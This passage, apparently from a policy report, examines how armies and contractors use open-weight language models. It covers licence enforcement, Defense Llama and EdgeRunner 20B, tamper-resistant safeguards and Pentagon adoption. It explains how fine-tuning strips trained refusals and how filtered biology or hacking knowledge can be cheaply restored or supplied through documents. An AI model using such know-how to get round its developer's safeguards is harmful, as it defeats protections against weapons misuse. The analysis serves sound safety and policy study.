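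There is also some doubt about which licence the researchers broke. Reuters called the base model Llama 2 but dated its release to February 2023, when Meta published the first Llama. Cheung also mixes the two, while *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, names Llama 2. The military ban is in the terms for Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Meta had offered the first version for research and non-commercial use, so military researchers could at least argue that they were doing research.

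Meta did not raise this point. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta could also have sent the researchers a notice ending their licence and sued, but probably to no effect. Even if the weights had copyright protection, US copyright law generally does not cover copying done entirely abroad, so Meta would have needed to find a relevant act inside the United States. A Chinese court might have heard an unfair-competition claim, as the Beijing court later did for Douyin. But that dispute was between two companies with competing apps, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese judge ordering the army's own academy to delete a model at an American company's request.

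Other Chinese defence researchers used Llama 2 itself, to which the ban clearly applied. In an October 2024 paper, a team at the state aircraft maker AVIC used the model to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while smaller learning programs adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. In one simulation, the combination raised the score for jamming strategies by about 25 to 31 percent, according to Cheung. Researchers at an institute of NORINCO, an arms maker under US sanctions, proposed using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in military exercises. Chinese police researchers have also worked with Llama to summarise incident reports and help set priorities.

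All of this is published research, some of it only a simulation, and none of it shows Llama in use on a battlefield. That may only be because outsiders learned of the work through publications. Researchers publish their experiments because their careers depend on it, while an army has no reason to publish a description of a working system. Cheung calls the licence terms "paper tigers", which fairly describes their effect on the PLA.

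### Contractors, cloud hosts and allies

American companies have more to lose from breaching a licence than the PLA's researchers do, so a licence can influence them without a lawsuit. Llama's ban on military use probably influenced them this way before Meta gave them permission in 2024.

Section 1498(b) removes only part of this risk, because it protects a contractor only for work done for the government and with the government's consent. A company may not be protected when it builds a demonstration in the hope of winning a contract, and it is not protected when it sells the same product to a bank. Contractors also often promise customers that they have the rights to everything they deliver, so a licence problem can lead to a dispute with the customer as well as with the developer.

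Cloud companies have further reason to be careful because they serve the same models to many private customers, for whom Section 1498(b) offers no protection, and want good relations with the developers whose next models they hope to host. A developer that objected to a government's use of its model might achieve more by complaining to the host than by suing the agency. This works only while the agency is using the host's copy, and the agency can download its own.

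Allied governments and their suppliers can't rely on the American rule for what they do at home. A British or Canadian contractor that ignored Llama's terms could face a claim in its own courts, which can order it to stop. The developer's copyright would be open to doubt there too, as Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have raised similar problems under Canadian and EU law. An allied defence ministry might still ask Meta for permission, if only because it expects to need the company's help later.

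Licences bind the organisations that worry about them, but those organisations can usually avoid the problem by choosing another model. A contractor that dislikes Llama's terms can build the army's system on gpt-oss or Gemma 4 instead. If a US agency wants a particular restricted model, it can give the contractor written consent to use it. Any copyright claim the developer has is then a claim for money against the United States.

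## Defence fine-tunes, and whether built-in limits survive them

A developer whose licence is hard to enforce can still build limits into the model. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, or keep dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. But a military customer often wants answers that a general-purpose model refuses to give, and a contractor with a copy of the weights can train the model to give them.

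### How a contractor makes a defence model

The contractor first chooses a base model with weights it can alter, a licence its lawyers accept and a size that suits the customer's hardware. Scale AI chose Llama 3 for a product that runs on government networks, while EdgeRunner AI chose the smaller gpt-oss model because it fits on a laptop. Palantir has customised Nvidia's Nemotron models.

Next the contractor gathers material that the base model covers poorly, such as field manuals and doctrine (the armed forces' official guidance on how to operate). The contractor usually turns this material into questions with sample answers, because soldiers will use the finished system by asking it questions. Experts can write these by hand, which is slow and expensive, or another language model can draft them from the documents.

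Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers closer to the samples. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, a product page, also describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people show which answers they prefer and training makes such answers more likely. Scale used this mainly for tone, because intelligence agencies have style guides for their reports and analysts do not want a chatbot's cheerful manner.

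The contractor has to test whether the training worked and whether it weakened the model's other skills. A model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training on doctrine can make it worse at arithmetic or at following instructions. When the results are good enough, the contractor copies the model to the customer's closed network or device and installs software for logins, record-keeping and document search. The search software finds passages relevant to a question and includes them in the model's input, so the model can answer from a manual it never trained on.

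### Defense Llama

Scale AI announced Defense Llama on November 4, 2024, the same day Meta announced that it permitted military use. The training data included military doctrine, international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, and policies meant to match the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, according to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024). Scale suggested that a planner could ask the model how an enemy might attack an American base and then prepare for it. Users can reach the model only in controlled US government environments and only through Scale's platform, Donovan, so an agency that relies on Defense Llama depends more on Scale than on Meta.

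Scale built it largely because ordinary models refused too much. Dan Tadross, the company's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, explained this in an interview for DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users*. Commercial developers train their models not to discuss warfare with the general public, which Tadross thought entirely sensible. But the models kept refusing after Scale had installed them on classified networks for trained officials. An officer running an exercise might get the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution" and slam the laptop shut. (The Pentagon has also asked OpenAI for fewer refusals, so the complaint is not confined to open models.)

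Tadross showed the difference by putting the same questions to Defense Llama and an unnamed commercial model. When asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with the least harm to a civilian building nearby, the commercial model declined with an apology, while Defense Llama gave a long list of considerations, including the distance to the civilian building. The commercial model also refused to discuss what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, although that information is available in newspaper archives. The demonstration is decent evidence that the fine-tuning had reduced refusals, which a few examples can show, but it is poor evidence of accuracy because Scale picked the questions and the rival model.

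Some staff at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations, already had access on certain networks. Tadross would not say which networks or units, and there is little public information about how the staff used it.

Scale's website advertised the model with a similar question about bombing a concrete building. The answer in the advertisement recommended three guided bombs weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds. The Intercept (2024) asked munitions experts to assess the answer, and all of them thought it useless. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, pointed out that one of the weapons it described does not exist in the American arsenal. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, objected that the choice of bomb is only one of many factors in limiting civilian deaths. They also criticised the question for assuming a type of bomb before anyone had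 said what or where the building was.

Scale replied that the example was hypothetical and that it was "ridiculous" to treat it as output from the deployed model. It then captioned the example "for demo purposes only". The reply is a reasonable defence of the model, but an odd defence of an advertisement on a page promoting the model's accuracy. Scale did not answer when The Intercept asked whether military customers were using Defense Llama as the example showed.

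N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of the consultancy Armament Research Services, warned that a non-specialist is less likely to question wrong technical details. This concern applies to any model that a contractor has trained to refuse less, because a refusal at least sends the non-specialist to someone who knows the subject. Training on the law of armed conflict may help the model answer legal questions, but it does not ensure that the model will detect when a question omits facts needed for a lawful decision.

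Meta's chief strategy officer, David Wehner, praised the partnership in Scale's announcement, which described Defense Llama as a collaboration with Meta. The case shows that a contractor could reduce refusals that Meta had trained into Llama, but because Meta did not resist, it is not an example of a military customer overriding an unwilling developer. Scale's fine-tuning would have had the same effect on the weights if Meta had objected.

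### EdgeRunner 20B

Scale has published little about how well Defense Llama performs. EdgeRunner AI has published more about a later model. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, and compared the result with GPT-5, then one of the strongest closed models. They wanted a model that would still work after an enemy had cut the network or destroyed the data centre, and that could handle classified material without sending it anywhere.

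The team trained the model on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. Language models did most of the preparation. One summarised each document, and another used the summary and a short extract to write questions and answers. A third checked each pair and passed it, corrected it or threw it out. The team made more than 40 full training runs to find good settings, and the worst run it reported made about six times as many errors on infantry questions as the final model.

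The researchers then wrote four tests, covering combat arms (mostly infantry work), combat medicine, general military knowledge and cyber. AI helped to write the questions for the first three, and three Army officers with a combined 45 years' experience checked them. A former Army cyber specialist wrote the cyber questions without AI. Both models gave free-text answers, and another AI model, built on Llama 3.3, graded them. Each model took the tests at three settings for how long it reasons before answering.

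| Test | Questions | Low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | No clear difference | No clear difference | EdgeRunner better |
| Combat medicine | 446 | No clear difference | No clear difference | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

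EdgeRunner 20B beat GPT-5 in three of the twelve comparisons and lost in two, and the other seven showed no statistically significant difference. On general military knowledge, where the large number of questions makes small gaps detectable, the two models' error rates were within about 6 percent of each other at every setting. EdgeRunner 20B's clearest loss was in medicine, where it made about 70 percent more errors than GPT-5 at high reasoning, which is worrying in a tool for medics.

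FitzGerald and colleagues claim that EdgeRunner 20B has "military task parity" with GPT-5, but they count all seven unclear results as matches. With 142 questions, even a large difference can look like chance. At medium reasoning, EdgeRunner 20B made an estimated 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber test and 32 percent more on the medical one, but neither difference was statistically significant. It is fairer to say that a model small enough for a laptop came close to GPT-5 on questions about military documents, and that the smaller tests can't measure how close.

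Everyone on the team works for EdgeRunner AI, which sells the model and wrote the tests. The company keeps the questions secret on national security grounds, though it invites US service members and civil servants to audit them. The system that produced the training data also helped produce three of the four tests. The team changed the instructions and removed questions that closely matched the training records, but the model had still been trained on similar questions, and GPT-5 had not. Only the cyber test was made without that system, and EdgeRunner 20B did not win it at any setting. The main comparison also leaves out the original gpt-oss-20b, so it doesn't show how much of the performance came from the fine-tuning.

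The checks for lost general ability are more convincing, because they used six public tests that EdgeRunner did not write, covering subjects including science, school mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions. Only one of 18 comparisons with the original model showed a significant loss, in school mathematics at the low reasoning setting, which is about what chance would produce. A careful contractor can apparently add a lot of military knowledge to an open model without damaging its general ability.

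The company also argues that local models save money. It estimated that a cloud model would cost $249 a year for a person who asks 25 questions each working day, and $14,454 for a system that checks a data feed every minute around the clock. The estimate favours EdgeRunner because it leaves out the cost of the laptop and of making the model, but heavy users could plausibly save a lot.

The study did not measure refusals, and FitzGerald and colleagues were still preparing tests for them. They wrote that defence work needs "significantly different treatments" from consumer use. EdgeRunner 20B is therefore evidence that a contractor can add knowledge to an open model, while the evidence on removing refusals comes from Scale's demonstration and academic research.

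### Limits that are harder to train away

Training a model to refuse requests leaves most of its underlying knowledge in place, and further training can easily weaken the refusals. Researchers have therefore looked for tamper-resistant methods, which make a limit hard to remove. One of them, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that circuit breaking worked well until someone changed the model. Even training the model further on harmless text about other subjects quickly made the safeguard ineffective. A contractor that only wanted to teach a model about truck maintenance could therefore destroy this kind of safeguard by accident.

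The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute among others, tried filtering the training data instead. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and, for the others, removed documents that might teach them about biological threats.

A program first searched each document for a list of suspicious terms, and more than 90 percent of documents contained too few to need further review. The strictest filter discarded the rest, which made up 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4 percent in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small AI model to review the flagged documents in the final stage and restore the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed there to about 5 percent. The filtering used less than 1 percent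 of the computing needed for training, so its cost would not deter a large developer.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two biology tests, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on biology papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

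But a very weak safeguard may still be weak after a tenfold improvement. The team's four attempts to restore the knowledge took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter costs under $100 for someone who already has the right data and knows how to train a model.

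O'Brien and colleagues largely accept this. They expect good data to be the real obstacle, because anyone who can run a hundred steps of training can usually run thousands. The biology collection they used is part of a set of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and they estimate that gathering good data for such training could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Their collection was a fairly harmless substitute for the material a weapons maker would want. Nobody knows how much harder the real material would be to assemble or how well a model would learn from it.

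Later research supports filtering over other safeguards but gives little reason to think it lasts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares filtering with unlearning, in which a developer trains a finished model to suppress something it has already learned. In models with 1.8 billion weights, restoring the lost ability took 13 times as much text after filtering out individual tokens as after unlearning. After filtering out whole documents, as in *Deep Ignorance*, it took only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning. The benefit evidently depends a lot on the type of filter and on what researchers compare it with.

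Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the AI Security Institute, studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text. Biologists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, leaving all viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. This filtering made the larger models clearly worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affected their performance on other tasks. Further training on the missing proteins restored the ability but made the models slightly worse at other tasks. This training cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model.

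Undoing the filter cost more for larger models, which is mildly good news for developers of very large ones. But the largest model in the study is tiny by commercial standards, so it would be unwise to extrapolate far. Even if undoing the filter on a leading model cost a thousand times as much, it would cost about $80,000, less than many defence contractors charge for a small study.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models answered biology questions well when they could read a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied documents. Defence systems routinely give models documents to read. EdgeRunner's product, for instance, searches files the user selects and gives the model the relevant passages.

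### What filtering cannot remove

Most limits that developers want to place on governments concern the use of ordinary abilities. Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, and Meta's policy bans espionage. A model that can summarise customer complaints can also summarise intercepted messages, and no developer could filter out that ability without ruining the product.

O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from propensities, meaning general tendencies such as writing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, but a propensity doesn't depend on any particular set of facts. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* offers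 this explanation only as a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far. If it is right, a developer cannot make a model durably unwilling to help an army by removing military texts from its training data.

The useful targets for filtering are narrow, technical subjects. Biological weapons are the best example, and most governments claim to want no help with them. Hacking is harder to filter because it overlaps with ordinary programming, and it is a skill many governments want.

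### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to filter hacking ability out of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model has roughly 3 trillion weights and is a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at breaking into software. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training text and to security exercises among its reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general programming tasks.

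Moonshot then tested the effect of the removal in-house. It gave the models recently disclosed flaws in real programs, such as the Linux kernel, and checked whether they could write a working attack within three attempts. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version 81 percent, and the older Kimi K3 33.3 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

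Without filtering, the score would have risen by about 57 points from one model to the next, and filtering prevented less than a sixth of that rise. Most of the improvement seems to have come from better programming ability in general. The released model did fail twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one, but it still succeeded at four in five, and the difference would hardly matter to an attacker with time to try several targets.

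The test is weak evidence about how filtering would work if a developer started earlier. The *Deep Ignorance* models were not trained on the forbidden documents at any stage, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on an existing model that could already write some attacks. Moonshot also tested the model only as released, so its figures don't show how quickly further training would close the gap.

Moonshot said it wanted only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). By Moonshot's own count, an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, even after the cuts, K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model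 from June 2026, on three simulated networks built for testing attacks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

The older Kimi K3 scored much lower, but TechInformed reported that British and American government testers still judged it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it instructions and initial access.

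### Casual users and states

Filtering most hinders people who use a model as released. Someone with a laptop and a passing interest in pathogens probably has no suitable training data, no experience of training models and no way to tell whether the answers are right. Having to assemble thousands of good documents might stop this person even if an extra $100 of computing does not. Very large models are also harder to retrain, since 3 trillion weights require far more hardware than 7 billion.

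A state with a serious military programme has most of the resources that a casual user lacks for restoring knowledge filtered out of a model's training data. Its laboratories and intelligence agencies hold documents that developers never had the chance to filter, its specialists can check the results, and it can rent or buy the computers. It may not even need to retrain the model, because it can connect the model to its own archive instead. For such a state, restoring the missing knowledge is much the same job as the fine-tuning that Scale and EdgeRunner already do.

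A smaller state that can download a model but has few engineers might find a filtered model noticeably less useful, at least until it gets help from a contractor.

Developers may gain more influence by withholding a capability than by trying to restrict it in published weights. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. The developer could then publish the reduced model and supply the full one only to governments it trusts. This would give it some control over who gets the full model, but only as long as no competitor publishes one just as strong.

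## How far governments have adopted open weights

The contractors Scale AI and EdgeRunner AI have adapted open models for military use, but far more US military personnel use closed ones. Some military offices were running open models by 2024, but the Pentagon's main AI portal offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, all closed models.

Officials' statements about open models are a poor guide to what their departments run. An official can praise open models without the department installing one, and an agency can sign an agreement with a developer months before there is anything to install. Public evidence probably also misses some use, because an office that downloads free weights may leave no public record, while closed models come with contracts and press releases.

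### Chat tools built on open models

In 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the military's main unclassified network. At launch the laboratory was experimenting with open models on machines it controlled and was not training them, according to a report on Nordot. In the laboratory's announcement, its chief information officer, Alexis Bonnell, called the chatbot "a critical bridge" for the period when larger commercial tools were still going through security checks. So the laboratory started with open models because it could use them while the alternatives awaited approval, not because it thought them better.

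More than 700,000 people across the Defense Department used NIPRGPT during its development and pilot phase, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. A spokesperson later described NIPRGPT as a set of commercial tools that industry had integrated, so some of these people may have used closed models.

The Army's chatbot, CamoGPT, is the clearest case of a military unit running open models itself. It had 75,000 users by August 2025 and worked on both the unclassified and secret networks, according to *Army Intelligence* (Comanse, 2025), an article in an Army magazine. Three soldiers and five contractors maintained it. One of them, the data engineer Aidan Doyle, said that the team did not train models and that "we simply host published, open-source models" from companies such as Meta, Google and the French developer Mistral. Doyle wanted an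 Army-specific model that could handle the service's acronyms and doctrine, but CamoGPT was still a prototype and the team had not built one.

The Army first deployed CamoGPT in the spring of 2024, about half a year before Meta announced that the military could use Llama. Comanse does not list the models CamoGPT ran then. If they included Llama, the Army was violating Meta's published terms, apparently without consequences.

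A second Army platform, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, offers both open and closed models. The contractor Ask Sage runs it under a five-year contract worth up to $49 million. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* lists OpenAI's models, Google's Gemini, Mistral and "several open-source LLMs". It also lists "LLM3A.3.3", which is probably a garbled Llama 3.3. The announcement's full title credits the platform with writing it. The Army has not published how often users pick each model, so the workspace shows only that open models are available.

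The start-up Legion Intelligence built SOFChat with Llama and launched it across US Special Operations Command in July 2025. Legion says SOFChat covers more than 70,000 personnel, but that includes everyone who could use it, and the company has an interest in making the number sound large. According to a Legion press release about an extended contract, the company uses Llama in "on-premises and austere environments", meaning the command's own machines and places with poor connections. Military Embedded Systems reports that the command also has cloud and hybrid systems, where Legion may well use other models. The number of people who reach Llama through SOFChat could therefore be much smaller than 70,000.

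Lockheed Martin, a contractor, uses Llama internally. This is sometimes cited as military adoption, but the government benefits from the work without holding the model. The company added Llama to LMText Navigator, a tool that searches and summarises company data on its own premises, and Lockheed Martin (2024) reported that more than 40,000 of its US employees were already using the capability. The report came out on the day Meta announced its permission, so the figure may include people who had used the tool before it contained Llama. According to Meta, Lockheed's Skunk Works, which designs advanced aircraft, also used Llama to build a virtual expert on the Joint Simulation Environment, a government flight simulator. The virtual expert helped engineers write code that would work with the simulator.

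There is even less evidence on gpt-oss. *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, cites a November 2025 WIRED report that the US military and its contractors were showing considerable interest in OpenAI's open models. EdgeRunner's fine-tuned version of gpt-oss is the best-documented result, but its published tests measured answers to questions and did not cover use by a military unit.

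### The claim of "dozens" of open models

A larger number has circulated since March 2026, when the security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote in *The Guardian* that the Pentagon "has already deployed dozens of open weight models". They argued that the department could manage without Anthropic, and that it would still have these models if every big technology company refused to supply it. The essay, which Schneier reprinted on Schneier on Security as *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, does not name the models or describe what the department does with them.

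Meta had also used the word "dozens" in its post about national security, but for the number of Llama's industry users rather than the number of models in a department. It claimed that "dozens of industry stakeholders" used Llama in work for the military and intelligence agencies.

Schneier and Sanders could still be right. A platform like CamoGPT can host several models, each in several sizes, and small open models also handle simpler tasks such as transcribing speech. A count of all these across a department of 3 million people could easily reach dozens. But the count wouldn't show how much people use each model, since nearly everyone on a platform may use the same one.

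Federal agencies' published inventories of AI uses cannot show how far the federal government has adopted open-weight models, because the Defense Department does not have to list its uses individually.

### GenAI.mil

On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal meant for its entire workforce, with Google's Gemini as the first model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told practically all employees to use it. By early February 2026, five of the six military branches had adopted it over their older tools, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Navy made it mandatory, while the Army let personnel keep some access to the models they already had. The exception was the Coast Guard, which belongs to a different department and was developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton.

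The Air Force shut down NIPRGPT at the end of December, months earlier than planned. Users had three weeks to move their work and no export tool to do it with. Running the models on machines it controlled had protected the Air Force from a developer's decisions, but it didn't protect users when their own leadership wanted something else.

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal on August 31, 2026. All three are approved for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). By that date, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the portal (Fortune, 2026).

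| Tool | Who uses it | Models | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT (2024–2025) | Air Force and other services | Open models at launch; later described as commercial tools | More than 700,000 users |
| CamoGPT | Army | Open models from Meta, Google, Mistral and others | 75,000 users |
| Army Enterprise LLM Workspace | Army | Open and closed | Contract worth up to $49 million |
| SOFChat | Special Operations Command | Llama in some settings | Offered to more than 70,000 people |
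| LMText Navigator | Lockheed Martin | Includes Llama | More than 40,000 employees |
| GenAI.mil | Whole Defense Department | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok | 1.7 million users |

These figures measure reach better than use, since someone who logged in to GenAI.mil once, on Hegseth's instruction, probably counts as a user. In May 2026 the department also claimed that personnel had deployed on the portal hundreds of thousands of agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Four months later an official with access to the portal told a reporter, "I can't build agents." The official may have had fewer permissions than others, or the department may define "agent" broadly.

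Even so, GenAI.mil has more than twenty times as many reported users as CamoGPT, the only military tool whose team has said it runs published open models.

### The agreements of May 2026

The Pentagon made its most prominent move towards open models after its dispute with Anthropic. On May 1, 2026, it announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks. The seven were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia and Reflection AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia. The Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. The agreements cover networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). In its announcement, the Pentagon promised "lawful operational use" and a system that would prevent dependence on any one vendor.

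Nvidia and Reflection were included to supply open models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that the department had signed up both proprietary companies and open source, "which is a new effort here at the department". The effort was not literally new, because the Air Force and the Army had been running open models for about two years. Michael was probably referring to agreements between the Pentagon's leadership and companies that specialise in such models. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima also described the deals with Nvidia and Reflection as new.

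Anyone could already download Nvidia's Nemotron models, and their licence allowed military use without asking permission, so the Pentagon did not need an agreement to obtain them. The agreement added help with installation, since all eight companies undertook to provide resources for deployment on the classified networks. Getting a model approved and working on those networks takes a lot of effort, even when the weights are free.

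Reflection had not released any models when it signed the agreement. It unveiled its first, Beam, on October 5 and presented it as a "workhorse" for businesses, developers and the public sector, according to Forlini (2026), in *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*. It released the weights on October 16, more than five months after the agreement. Beam has 501 billion weights, over four times as many as the larger gpt-oss model, so it has to run in a data centre.

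The Pentagon's announcements gave no deployment dates or prices. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already on contract, while others were still settling the details. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI companies, describes Reflection's government deals as "All memoranda, none priced". Its median forecast for Reflection's annual revenue at the end of 2027 is only $35 million.

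It is unclear whether anyone on a classified network uses Nemotron or Beam yet. When Michael described progress to reporters in September, the models he discussed were closed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his claim that users of the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for targeting, preferred ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude and found Grok faster than both. Michael had a strong incentive to praise the replacements, but his remarks are still decent evidence of which models Maven's users had received.

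### Palantir and Nvidia's offer

In June 2026, the month after the agreements, Palantir and Nvidia began offering agencies a customised open model that the agencies could keep. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) reported the offer on June 30. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* explains how the offer is supposed to work. Palantir customises a Nemotron model for the agency, which runs it on its own computers, if necessary with no connection to outside networks. The agency can train the model on its own data and keep improving it as staff use it and give feedback. Palantir's software controls which data the model may use and keeps records for auditors.

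The most important promise is that agencies "retain full ownership of the resulting models", including the weights. Otherwise, a contractor hired to fine-tune a model might own the improved version, or allow access only through its own platform, as Scale AI does with Defense Llama. An agency that has the weights could end its contract and take the model to a competitor.

The agency would still have to replace Palantir's software, which connects the model to the agency's data. Taxpayers paid for the development of Maven, for example, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026).

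Nvidia's post names no customer. Its examples are mostly civilian, such as food safety and highway maintenance, and describe what agencies could do with AI in general. Nvidia can afford to give away the model because customers will run it on Nvidia chips and may pay for its support software. For now, the offer is better evidence of what two vendors think agencies want than of any actual purchase.

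### The Energy Department and other governments

The US Energy Department has made a stronger public commitment to open models than the Pentagon has. In May 2026 Reflection agreed to supply models to the department's 17 national laboratories for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI and quantum computing to speed up research. The laboratories would customise the models for their data, and Reflection would use the department's computers, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). This too was a memorandum of understanding, signed before Reflection had released a model.

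A laboratory needs a model's weights if it wants to study how the model reaches its answers or retrain it on measurements nobody else has. Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, went further, telling Axios that scientists "can't do scientific discovery on a closed model" and comparing them to rocket engineers who can't open up the engine. That is too strong, since many scientists use closed models in their research.

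In August the Department of Energy announced that it would produce its own open-weight models for science. It is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the American company Arcee, and has asked companies and universities to contribute (Department of Energy, 2026). This is stronger evidence than the memorandum that the department prefers open models, because a department that only wanted a working chatbot would not make and publish its own model. But the project is only starting, so the announcement does not show that the laboratories depend on open models now.

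Axios reports that Mistral has worked with the governments of France and Singapore, and that Reflection has a partnership with South Korea to build a "sovereign AI cloud". All three governments evidently want an alternative to renting models from the largest American companies, but they may not hold the weights of the models they use. Mistral sells closed models as well as publishing open ones, and Reflection had no public model when Axios reported the deal.

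### Which reasons matter most

Officials and vendors give five main reasons for preferring open weights: working offline, protecting secret data, customisation, lower cost, and freedom from a vendor's decisions.

The best-supported reason for using an open model is that it can run where no suitable closed one is available. Legion uses Llama for Special Operations Command's own machines and for places with poor connections. EdgeRunner designed its model for laptops with no network connection. The Air Force's laboratory used open models while commercial ones were still awaiting approval. All three built working systems in response to these constraints.

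The need to keep data secret is, on its own, a weaker reason to use open weights. The Pentagon has used Claude, ChatGPT and Grok on classified networks, and the developer of a closed model may be unable to see anything that happens there, as the court found for Claude Gov. An agency can therefore sometimes keep its data from a vendor without holding the weights. Open weights do let the agency choose the machines and who runs them, which matters if it does not trust a cloud company either.

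NIPRGPT is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a closed alternative arrives. The Air Force dropped the popular tool, which had started out on open models, within weeks of getting Gemini through GenAI.mil. Other factors may also explain the decision, since the Air Force had always called NIPRGPT temporary, Hegseth wanted everyone on the new portal, and one department-wide tool is easier to manage than several. But if the Air Force had placed much value on running models itself, it could have kept NIPRGPT alongside the portal, as the Army did with its older tools.

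Customisation matters to the Energy Department's laboratories and to contractors that make defence models. It has mattered less in the military's own chat tools. CamoGPT's team ran models as their developers published them, though it wanted an Army-specific one. Closed developers also make special versions for the government, such as ChatGPT Mil, which the Pentagon calls "tailored to warfighter needs". An agency gets more control by customising open weights itself, but it needs staff who can train models, and a team of eight that already supports 75,000 users may not have time.

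A unit with its own weights can also connect the model to other software. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no such connection and could not read the official's inbox. The official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The complaint supports more flexible tools, but it is a weak argument for open weights because Claude is a closed model.

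The claims about cost come mainly from companies with something to sell. Poolside, which makes open models for closed networks, points out that an agency running a model on its own hardware pays no fee for each token. But the agency must pay for hardware, electricity and staff whether or not anyone uses the model. Nvidia reports that about two-thirds of companies already use open models and save money, but companies' savings are a poor guide to the costs of a classified network. Savings are most likely for systems that run constantly, as in EdgeRunner's estimate.

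Since the break with Anthropic, officials have emphasised freedom from a vendor's decisions more than any other reason. On the day of the May agreements, Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", according to Breaking Defense. Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* reports that he promised at a later event in Washington that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on one model. Open weights would address that concern more completely than any contract. Laskin made the sales pitch to Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it’s open".

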